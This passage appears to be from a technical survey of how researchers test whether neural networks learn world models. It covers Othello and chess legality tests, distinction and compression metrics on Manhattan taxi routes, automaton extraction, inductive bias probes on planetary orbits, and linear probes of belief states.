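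A second reference point helps in judging how large the excess is. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) compares models of an artificial language with two theoretical baselines: a completely naive model and one that knows the data-generating process perfectly. This comparison helps little with Mess3, because the two baselines almost coincide.

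### Legal moves in Othello

A legality test checks whether the network's most likely next token is one that could come next. It requires only the rules of the process, not its probabilities. The test is useless for Mess3, where every token is always possible, but it suits board games, most famously Othello.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Black moves first. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, if Black opens on E3, the white disc on E4 turns black, and if White replies on D3, the black disc on D4 turns white. The game ends when no legal moves remain.

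Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained transformers on records of such games. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, so the network receives the two moves above as E3, D3. The tokens don't give the colour of the disc, which discs flipped or the layout of the board. The researchers used about 140,000 championship games, holding back a fifth for validation, and 20 million synthetic training games made of random legal moves.

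The network trained on synthetic data gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen. The rate was 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network after removing every synthetic game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was only 0.02%. This rules out the possibility that the network relied only on memorized games, but it may have seen many of the test positions during training because different move orders can lead to the same board.

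A predictor that tracks nothing can still get a high legality score. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 keeps no record of the game, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its prediction is legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its probabilities are also exactly right until a column fills up, which usually happens near the end of the game, so the average loss would hardly reveal the problem either.

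### States as sets of possible futures

Vafa and colleagues base a stricter test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about *deterministic finite automata*. These have a finite number of states, and in each state every token either leads to a single next state or is illegal. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. According to the theorem, the smallest automaton for a language has one state for each class of equivalent histories, so for any two of its states, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. If we fill the Hankel matrix with 1 for every legal sequence and 0 for every illegal one, each distinct row corresponds to a state.

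The continuation that separates two states can be several tokens long. Suppose a walker starts in room 2 of a row of four rooms, numbered 1 to 4. The token L moves the walker one room to the left, and R moves the walker one room to the right, if there is a room on that side.

| Room | Legal next token | Legal next two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | RL, RR |
| 2 | L, R | LR, RL, RR |
| 3 | L, R | LL, LR, RL |
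| 4 | L | LL, LR |

Rooms 2 and 3 allow the same next tokens, but RR is legal only from room 2 and LL only from room 3.

A predictor that starts with R and then always predicts the reverse of the last move with certainty scores 100% on a legality test, because the walker can always go back. But it does not track the room. The history R, L ends in room 2 and the history R, R, L ends in room 3, yet after both the predictor allows only alternating moves starting with R. It never allows R, R, the shortest continuation that would tell the rooms apart. It also treats the same room differently depending on how the walker got there. The histories R and R, R, L both end in room 3, but the predictor allows only L after the first and only R after the second.

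Vafa and colleagues propose two measures, *distinction* and *compression*, that detect these two mistakes. For a pair of histories, the *boundary* is the set of shortest continuations that are possible after the first history but not after the second. The rules determine the true boundary, and the network's predictions determine a second one.

- **Distinction** uses histories that reach different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network allows after the first history and not after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that the rules confirm.
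- **Compression** uses histories that reach the same state, so the true boundary is empty. A pair scores 1 if the network's boundary is empty too, and 0 otherwise.

The reversing predictor scores 0 for recall on the first pair of histories above and 0 for compression on the second. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network would pass both tests if its set of possible next tokens were exactly right after every history. The reversing predictor's scores are consistent with this result because its set leaves out legal moves.

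A trained network gives every token some probability, so the experimenter has to decide when a continuation counts as allowed. Vafa and colleagues require every token in it to have a probability above 0.01. They can't check every possible continuation, so for the compression test they sample 30 from the network after the first history in a pair and check whether the network also allows them after the second. If it rejects any of them, the pair scores 0.

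### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to transformers trained on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence lists the origin and destination, then compass directions such as N or SW, and finally an end token. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

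The researchers did not know the routes the drivers had taken, so they generated three datasets: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks. They trained a network with 89 million parameters on the first dataset and networks with 1.5 billion parameters on the other two. They also tested the two Othello networks from the 2022 experiment.

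| Training data | Top prediction legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi networks score almost perfectly on legality, and the one trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. But none does well on compression. The random-walk network scores 100% when the continuations are one token long and 50% when they are complete routes, so a test of the next token alone would not have revealed the failure. The synthetic Othello network is close to perfect on every measure.

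The scores depend on the cutoff. In a smaller set of trials, the random-walk network's compression was 0.16 with a cutoff of 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.0001, compression rose to 0.79 and distinction recall was still 0.97. With a cutoff of 0.000001, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. No cutoff gave a perfect result on both, so the network differs from the map, but the compression score of 0.50 is not a natural measure of how much. The scoring is also harsh, since a pair fails if a single token has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other.

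Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of intersections, had the network generate a route for each, and fed the routes to an algorithm that kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route took an illegal turn, the algorithm added the false street that allowed the largest number of the route's subsequent moves. The resulting map contains streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they argue that the network's errors are more than occasional random mistakes in routes generated from a correct map.

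Finally, they tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with another legal one. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by the network's least likely legal move, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 66%. At a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 51% of the time when the chance of replacement was 75%. In Othello, when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal move, 5% of the championship network's games were valid, while at least 96% of the synthetic network's games were valid at every rate tested.

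### Later results on taxis and chess

The original random-walk network's 2024 scores are not a limit on what transformers can learn about Manhattan. That network went through its training data once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that performance on this task generally does not converge in a single pass, and trains for six. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that training networks to predict several tokens at once improves compression.

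Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the original random-walk network. From these, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In 89% of cases, they could also recover the intersection that each legal move leads to. They conclude that the network contains an accurate map but sometimes fails to track the current position on it, because the vectors for different intersections overlap and interfere.

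Such slips are more common on unusual routes, and the tests include many unusual routes. The pairs of intersections in the map experiment were typically 32 moves apart, while training rides started 9 moves from their goal. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection for both histories, so the errors came later, along the continuations. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the goal farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

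They also strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, which raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and success on adversarial detours from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, although much of the failure remained. They found an accurate internal map only in the networks trained on random walks. In the shortest-path network, just 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% test. The networks that scored worst on the output tests therefore seem to have had poor maps.

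In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched more aggressively for failures in chess. They call a network *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal history. They point out that learning to generate all the valid sequences and no others is impossible from samples alone, even for finite automata, but that soundness is possible in theory. They trained 24 transformers on random games and on games between good players. On test games, the transformers trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

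An adversary then played White against each network from 1,000 different openings. At every turn, it chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Choosing these moves requires only the rules and the network's output probabilities. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, the adversary forced an illegal move from 97% of the openings, compared with 67% for random play and 52% for the detour strategy, which always chooses the least likely legal move. Playing only legal moves against the detour strategy is therefore weak evidence that a network is sound.

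The same adversary succeeded much less often against a network trained on 16 million human games, from just under 40% of the openings. But when the game began with 60 random legal moves, the figure rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity think the network had seemed sound because it kept games close to those in its training data. Many of their networks also became very unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in training. A network that only tracked the board and applied the rules would not fail in this way.

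### Extracting an automaton with queries

Researchers reconstructed automata from neural networks long before these experiments. Early methods divided a recurrent network's hidden states into regions, treated each region as a state of the automaton and recorded the transitions between them. The result depended heavily on how the researchers chose the regions. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) combined this idea with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

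L* learns an automaton using two types of query. A *membership query* tests whether a sequence belongs to the language. An *equivalence query* tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which it fails. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each test suffix, and treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state. After a counterexample, it adds a suffix that separates prefixes it had wrongly grouped together.

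Weiss and colleagues used a trained recurrent network, which accepts or rejects sequences, to answer L*'s queries. For a membership query, the experimenter runs the network on the sequence and uses only its output. Equivalence queries also use the network's hidden states. The method groups these states into a few regions, explores the transitions between regions and compares the result with the automaton L* has proposed. If the two disagree about a sequence, the method checks the network's output on it. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping is too coarse, and the method splits a region.

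The method thus uses hidden states to guide the search, but every counterexample is a fact about the outputs. Searching with random sequences requires only outputs, but was much less effective. For a network trained to recognize balanced brackets, the full method extracted an automaton that handled eight levels of nesting, while random sampling reached two in the same time.

The method worked well on small languages. It extracted automata from networks trained on random ten-state automata, and the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of 1,000-token sequences. It also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly, but the method soon revealed that it wrongly accepted "25.net".

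The extraction method never found a usable automaton for that network. After almost three minutes, it proposed one with 134 states that was nearly useless even on the training data. Weiss and colleagues also warn that agreement between the automaton and the grouped hidden states does not guarantee that the network is equivalent to the automaton. Even a perfect extraction would describe only which sequences the network accepts.

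### What a pass or a fail establishes

A network that gives the wrong probabilities in a context the process can produce does not match the process, whatever its internals are like. The random-walk taxi network, for example, does not reproduce the random walks exactly, however good its map may be. But a failed output test doesn't show why the network failed. It might lack a map, lose track of its position or choose badly among moves it represents correctly. Beckmann and colleagues had to examine and alter the network's activations to distinguish these possibilities.

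The context also has to be one that the process can produce. A process that generates only shortest paths never takes an arbitrary detour, so failure after one does not show that a network has mislearned that process. Distinction recall has a similar problem. The true boundary includes every legal route, but a perfect predictor of shortest paths would allow only the shortest, so its recall would be low even though it matched its training data exactly. The shortest-path networks' scores are therefore evidence that they didn't learn the street map, not that they mislearned the process that generated their data. This objection doesn't apply to random walks, which can take any street.

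When a network passes a test, the result applies to the contexts tested and to others drawn in the same way. If 1,000 random contexts produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate for such contexts is below about 0.3%. An adversary may still find errors easily, as the chess results show.

Even if a network passed the test in every possible context, its outputs would not show how it produced them. The synthetic Othello network's near-perfect record of legal moves, for example, does not show whether it applies the rules of the game to a stored board or works some other way. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes a 2024 investigation in which a group of student researchers found something messier than stored rules and a board in Othello networks. One neuron, for instance, responded when A4 had just been played and B4 and C4 were occupied, and marked B4, C4 and D4 as belonging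 to one player. The students conjectured that the network works out the board by adding up many local rules like this one, some of which are wrong in particular positions or contradict each other.

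## Testing how a network extrapolates: the planetary orbit experiments

Output tests on a fixed network check how well it does the task it was trained on. An experimenter can also train the network a little further on a few examples of a new task and see how it extrapolates to other inputs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version of this test an *inductive bias probe*. (A foundation model is a network trained on broad data that people then adapt to other tasks.) An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others when several fit the data. Every learner has one, because a finite dataset never determines how to extrapolate.

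Suppose a network has learned that two different lists of Othello moves lead to the same board. If a new task depends only on the board, a few examples should be enough for the network to give both lists the same answer.

### How the inductive bias probe works

The experimenter first postulates a state, which is a function φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. In Othello, x is the list of moves and φ(x) is the board. The test then has four steps:

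1. Generate a small dataset whose outputs depend on the input only through its state. If there are finitely many states, a coin toss can give each one the label 0 or 1.
2. *Fine-tune* a copy of the network on this dataset, which means training it further from the weights it already has.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat with many datasets, starting from the original weights each time, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

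Accuracy is not the measure, because a state that doesn't appear in the small dataset could have either label. Vafa and colleagues instead measure whether the predictions follow the boundaries between states:

```
R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x')  given  φ(x) = φ(x') )
D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x')  given  φ(x) ≠ φ(x') )
```

Here m_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D, and the probabilities are taken over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state.

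The walker from the previous section, who starts in room 2 of a row of four, gives a small example. The histories LR and RL end in room 2, while R and RRL end in room 3. Suppose each dataset contains one other history from each room, LRLR for room 2 and RLRRL for room 3, with that room's label. A network that used only the last move would then give room 2's label to every history ending in R and room 3's label to every history ending in L. Its predictions for the four possible labellings are:

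| Labels of rooms 2 and 3 | LR (room 2) | RL (room 2) | R (room 3) | RRL (room 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

LR and RL agree in two of the four rows, as do R and RRL, so R-IB is 0.5. Of the four pairs of histories from different rooms, two (LR with R, and RL with RRL) agree in every row, and the other two agree in half the rows. The average agreement is 0.75, so D-IB is 0.25.

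A network that tracked the room would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5. D-IB can't be higher unless the network contradicts the labels, because the coin tosses give both rooms the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is a perfect score. If we rescale in the natural way here, the last-move network scores 0 for R-IB and 0.5 for D-IB.

Neither score means much alone. After rescaling, a network that always answered 0 would get a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, and one that answered at random would get an R-IB of 0 and a perfect D-IB.

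For states that vary continuously, such as the position of a planet, exact agreement is too strict a test. The orbit experiment instead averages the squared difference between the network's predictions for two inputs over all the datasets. It compares this average with the same average for an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state as its input and learns from the same datasets. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, plotting one average against the other gives a 45-degree line.

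### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with one to ten planets, each moving under the gravity of its star alone. They recorded the x and y coordinates of every body once a week in half of the sequences and once every six months in the rest. Each coordinate went into one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so a bin was about 0.014 AU wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

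The latent process here is Newtonian mechanics. Its state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, but the tokens give only the positions. The state determines the next position.

On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Simply repeating the last position accounts for about 99.8% of the variation around an orbit's average position. But the network's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than this simple predictor's, so it had clearly learned a great deal about how planets move.

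For the inductive bias probe, the researchers built 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output was a different linear function of the six numbers in a planet's Newtonian state. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset, and the results were far from the 45-degree line. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

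Some of this failure was unavoidable. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the training sequences contain little information about it, whereas the oracle receives it as an input. Vafa and colleagues largely removed this problem by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and fine-tuning it on two points from each trajectory before testing it on the rest of that trajectory. The results were still poor.

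They then tested how well the network could predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them. For our solar system, they fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the points along the planets' orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

For a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. They also included two points from each of 1,000 test systems. These points reveal the scale of the force in that system, since only the distance changes along an orbit. The researchers then used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to look for a law in the network's predictions. They ran the search on five samples, which they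 call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each.

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of the five don't contain the distance. The oracle for this test predicted the force from the two training points whose true states were closest. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the labels contained enough information to recover the law.

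Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the samples are all drawn at random from the predictions of the same fine-tuned network. A simpler explanation is that no short formula fits these predictions, so the search returns a different formula for each sample. Under either explanation, the fine-tuned network did not use the inverse-square law.

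### Lattices and Othello boards

The researchers ran the finite version of the probe on two other processes. In the first, a walker moves left or right or stays put on a row of up to five positions, called a lattice. The second is the board game Othello. They tested transformers, two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer recurrent designs (Mamba and Mamba-2).

As a baseline, they trained randomly initialized copies of each architecture on the same small datasets. The table gives R-IB first and D-IB second, with five positions in the lattice.

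| Architecture | Lattice, untrained | Lattice, pretrained | Othello, untrained | Othello, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.69 |

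On the lattice, training on sequences of moves raised R-IB in every architecture and D-IB in all but the transformer. The scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew.

In Othello, pretraining left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB. By these measures, a transformer that had seen 20 million games extrapolated less in line with the board than one that had seen none. Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained both on a real question about the board, whether Black or White has more discs, the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the one without pretraining reached 75.4%. Pretraining had taught the transformer something useful about the board that the two scores did not capture.

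The researchers say that networks with better scores on the probe also did better on this question and on two similar ones. Their combined score is R-IB divided by 1 − D-IB, and they report the size of its correlations with performance but not the sign. Recomputing the correlations with accuracy from the published results for all ten networks gives the same sizes, about 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with higher combined scores did worse. The correlations are also negative among just the five pretrained networks. The published numbers therefore don't support the claim that the probe predicts how well a network will learn new tasks.

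The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. With 10 per dataset, the pretrained Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500, R-IB fell to 0.58 and D-IB rose to 0.85.

### Grouping states by their legal next tokens

If the networks don't extrapolate by the true state, they may use a coarser version of it. Vafa and colleagues tested one candidate, the *next-token partition*, which groups states that allow the same next tokens. On a lattice with five positions, the walker can move either way from positions 2, 3 and 4, so these form one group, and each end position is its own group. In Othello, two boards belong to the same group if they have the same legal moves, even if their discs differ greatly.

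To test this idea, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of distinct states in the same group and pairs in different groups. For the pretrained Othello transformer, it was 0.46 within groups and 0.63 between them. D-IB was lower within groups for all five architectures, both in Othello and on the lattice. Boards with the same legal moves were therefore more likely to get the same prediction on an unrelated task.

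The researchers found a similar pattern in another experiment, where they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the true board.

The information that separates such boards was probably available in the pretrained 2025 networks, but fine-tuning on 100 examples didn't make use of it. The synthetic Othello network from the previous section is a different network, but it trained on a similar number of games and distinguished boards almost perfectly by the continuations they allow.

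The lattice networks are harder to judge. Their most likely next token was always legal, but staying put is legal everywhere, so a network could achieve this without representing the walker's position.

### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the orbit network's failure in how it was set up. They found the first problem in its input. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own embedding, which starts out random, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from the data, including that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

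To see how well it had done so, they looked for the direction in the released network's embeddings that best matched the true coordinate. The fit had an R² of about 0.86 for both x and y. With bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of space cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

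This argument has a gap. The network predicts positions far more accurately than 11 AU, so it must be able to get more out of the embeddings than a straight line through them does. Liu and colleagues concede that the map could be stored nonlinearly, but they show that a good linear map is achievable with other settings. In small experiments on sine waves, they found

```
1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)
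```

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. According to this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The other solution is to remove the bins and give the network the coordinates as plain numbers. The earlier experimenters had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attributed this to small errors that build up when the network predicts many steps in a row, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks with continuous inputs predicted orbits better than those with bins at every training set size.

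They still did not represent forces accurately. Liu and colleagues suspected that the network was using Kepler's approach, which came before Newton's: fit an ellipse to all the past positions, then continue along it. A planet's next position doesn't require such a long history. For a short time step Δt,

```
r(t + Δt) ≈ 2 r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · F(t)/m
```

where r is the planet's position, F the force on it and m its mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the star. Two positions are therefore enough, provided the network can work out the force. So the researchers trained networks that could see only the last two positions and compared them with networks that could see 100.

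To find out what each network represented, they trained linear probes on the activations at many points, including the inputs and outputs of every attention and MLP block, and kept the best fit for each quantity. For the force they probed its strength and its x and y components. For the ellipse they probed the lengths of its two half-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the star and is longer for more elongated orbits. The best fits had these approximate R² values:

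| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

At intermediate context lengths, the ellipse fit improved and the force fit worsened as the network saw more positions. The networks with long contexts also predicted orbits more accurately over many steps, so an output test would have ranked the networks with less accurate forces higher.

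These probes are weaker evidence of a force calculation than the fits suggest. By the formula above, the force is approximately a linear combination of the next, current and previous positions. A linear probe with access to all three can therefore recover much of the force from any accurate predictor, whether or not the network calculated the force first. The approximation is poor when a planet passes close to the star, because the time step is then too long. Liu and colleagues did not test whether altering the supposed force inside a network changed the predicted path. Their orbits were also simpler, with one planet, one time step and a star whose mass never varied.

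The ellipse result also makes the original inductive bias probe harder to interpret. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it. The ellipse and the planet's place on it also determine its position and velocity, provided we know which way it is moving. A network that fits ellipses can therefore represent the whole state in different coordinates. Vafa and colleagues say the choice of coordinates doesn't affect their probe because it depends only on whether two states are equal. That is true for Othello and the lattice, but in the orbit experiment the outputs are linear functions of masses, positions and velocities. A network that extrapolated smoothly in the shape of the ellipse could therefore score poorly despite having an equivalent state.

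### Whether a failure shows that the state is absent

A network that fails after fine-tuning may never have represented the state, may have represented it in a form that a few steps of training did not use, or may have lost it during those steps. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the orbit network lost its representation of the state during fine-tuning.

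They repeated the force experiment with a transformer of the same size. In one version they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe to read the force from its activations. In another they fine-tuned all the weights, as in the original experiment. They then compared the predicted and true forces on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
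|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the activations in the later layers were very different from the original ones. The neurons whose weights had changed most carried less information about the planet's speed and distance, but their information about mass was intact. Internò and colleagues attribute these changes to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but it can't be complete, because the five wrong laws came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different stars.

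The linear probe's success doesn't show that the network represents Newton's law either. Internò and colleagues ran a symbolic regression on the probe's predictions, and the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term made of sines. One of the simpler formulas they list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. They don't report how well the probe performs on an untrained transformer, which would show how much of the 0.91 comes from training on orbits. Still, the contrast between 0.91 and 0.05 is strong evidence that full fine-tuning can fail to use information that a linear map can extract from the network before fine-tuning.

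Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have already learned something it hadn't. In the same paper, networks trained to predict a simulated supernova did badly at that task, and a linear probe could hardly recover the internal energy of the gas from them. Yet after full fine-tuning, their energy predictions had a correlation of 0.71. The networks had presumably learned to predict energy from the fine-tuning labels, which is why the untrained baselines in the lattice and Othello experiments matter.

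Further evidence comes from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026). Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The network never saw coordinates, but the layout of the world map appeared in its activations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on a single kind of question about them. Fine-tuning on angle questions also enabled the network to answer many of the other kinds of question about the new cities, but fine-tuning on distance questions did not.

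Both versions started from the same network with the same map, so a missing map can't explain the failure after training on distances. Park suggests that the network may store the map in disconnected pieces, or that gradient descent, the standard training method, may not make the right changes to it. Adding new cities differs from predicting a new function of a known state, but it depends on fine-tuning in the same way.

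Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test that changed no weights. They gave three 2025 large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force on it at 10 of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other points were poor. Damage from fine-tuning can't explain that result, but these models weren't trained specifically on orbits, so it is weak evidence about the orbit network.

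The original claim was about how a network learns, and the experiments support it for the fine-tuning methods they used. Vafa and colleagues chose this question because people use foundation models as starting points for new tasks. Whether the state is present inside the network is a separate question, and the probe lacks a positive control for it. The oracle receives the true state as its input, so its success does not show that a transformer with the same state in its activations would pass. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained on two positions would make a good control, since a linear probe reads the force from them almost perfectly. If these networks also predicted forces badly after fine-tuning, the orbit network's failure would be very weak evidence that it had no representation of force.

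## Reading hidden states from activations

An activation probe leaves the network's weights as they are, so it avoids the damage that fine-tuning may have done in the orbit experiments. For the linear belief probe described earlier, regression finds the matrix W and the vector c that minimize

```
Σ_i  || b_i − (W a_i + c) ||²
```

where a_i is the network's activation vector in context i and b_i is the exact belief. The experimenter scores the probe by its average squared error or its R². For three hidden states and 64 activations, W and c contain 195 numbers between them. With tens of thousands of contexts, a probe this small can't memorize the answers.

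### A fractal predicted in advance

In their 2024 experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on ten-token sequences from Mess3, with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. Tokens are much stronger evidence with these parameters than in the running example. A single 0 raises the belief in state 1 from 1/3 to 0.85, rather than to 0.6.

The three entries of a belief add to one, so we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle with one corner per hidden state. Updating on a 0 sends every point into a smaller, distorted triangle that reaches towards the corner for state 1. The other two tokens do the same for the other corners. Every belief after one or more tokens therefore lies in one of three small triangles, after two or more in one of nine smaller ones, and so on. The beliefs form a fractal, which the researchers could compute from the three operators without looking at a network.

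They then fitted a linear probe to the residual stream after the last layer. Its outputs reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. For comparison, a probe that always output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would have a mean squared error of about 0.13 per entry after a single token.

Several controls support the result. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and the probe's error fell along with the training loss. A probe fitted on 20% of the contexts did about equally well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link to the inputs, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. So regression does not produce fractals from just any set of activations. But none of these controls measures how much a linear probe could read from the raw tokens.

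Mess3's next-token probabilities determine the belief, so if a network predicts accurately, its last residual vector must contain the belief. But the softmax, which comes between this vector and the probabilities, is nonlinear, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that a linear map can recover the belief.

### Beliefs about the whole future

Shai and colleagues also trained a network on a process whose next-token probabilities do not determine the belief. The process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can reach 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token.

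Here the probe failed on every layer taken alone, including the last, but succeeded when the researchers joined the activations from all the layers into one vector. The distances between the network's representations of pairs of beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between the next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

This fit is less demanding than the one for Mess3, because the joined vector has at least 256 entries and there are only 36 beliefs. If each belief had its own cluster of activations in a different direction, a linear map could arrange the clusters in any pattern. The result is good evidence that the network distinguishes the beliefs, but weaker evidence about their geometry.

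Although training scores only next-token predictions, the earlier argument about the cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit applies here too. The first bit of a triple doesn't help predict the second, but a network that has lost the first bit can't predict the third, and training penalizes that failure.

Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network can predict optimally only if its state contains everything the past reveals about the future, since that state is its only memory. The theorem does not carry over directly to transformers, which can look back at earlier positions. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the same information must be present somewhere across a transformer's layers at each position.

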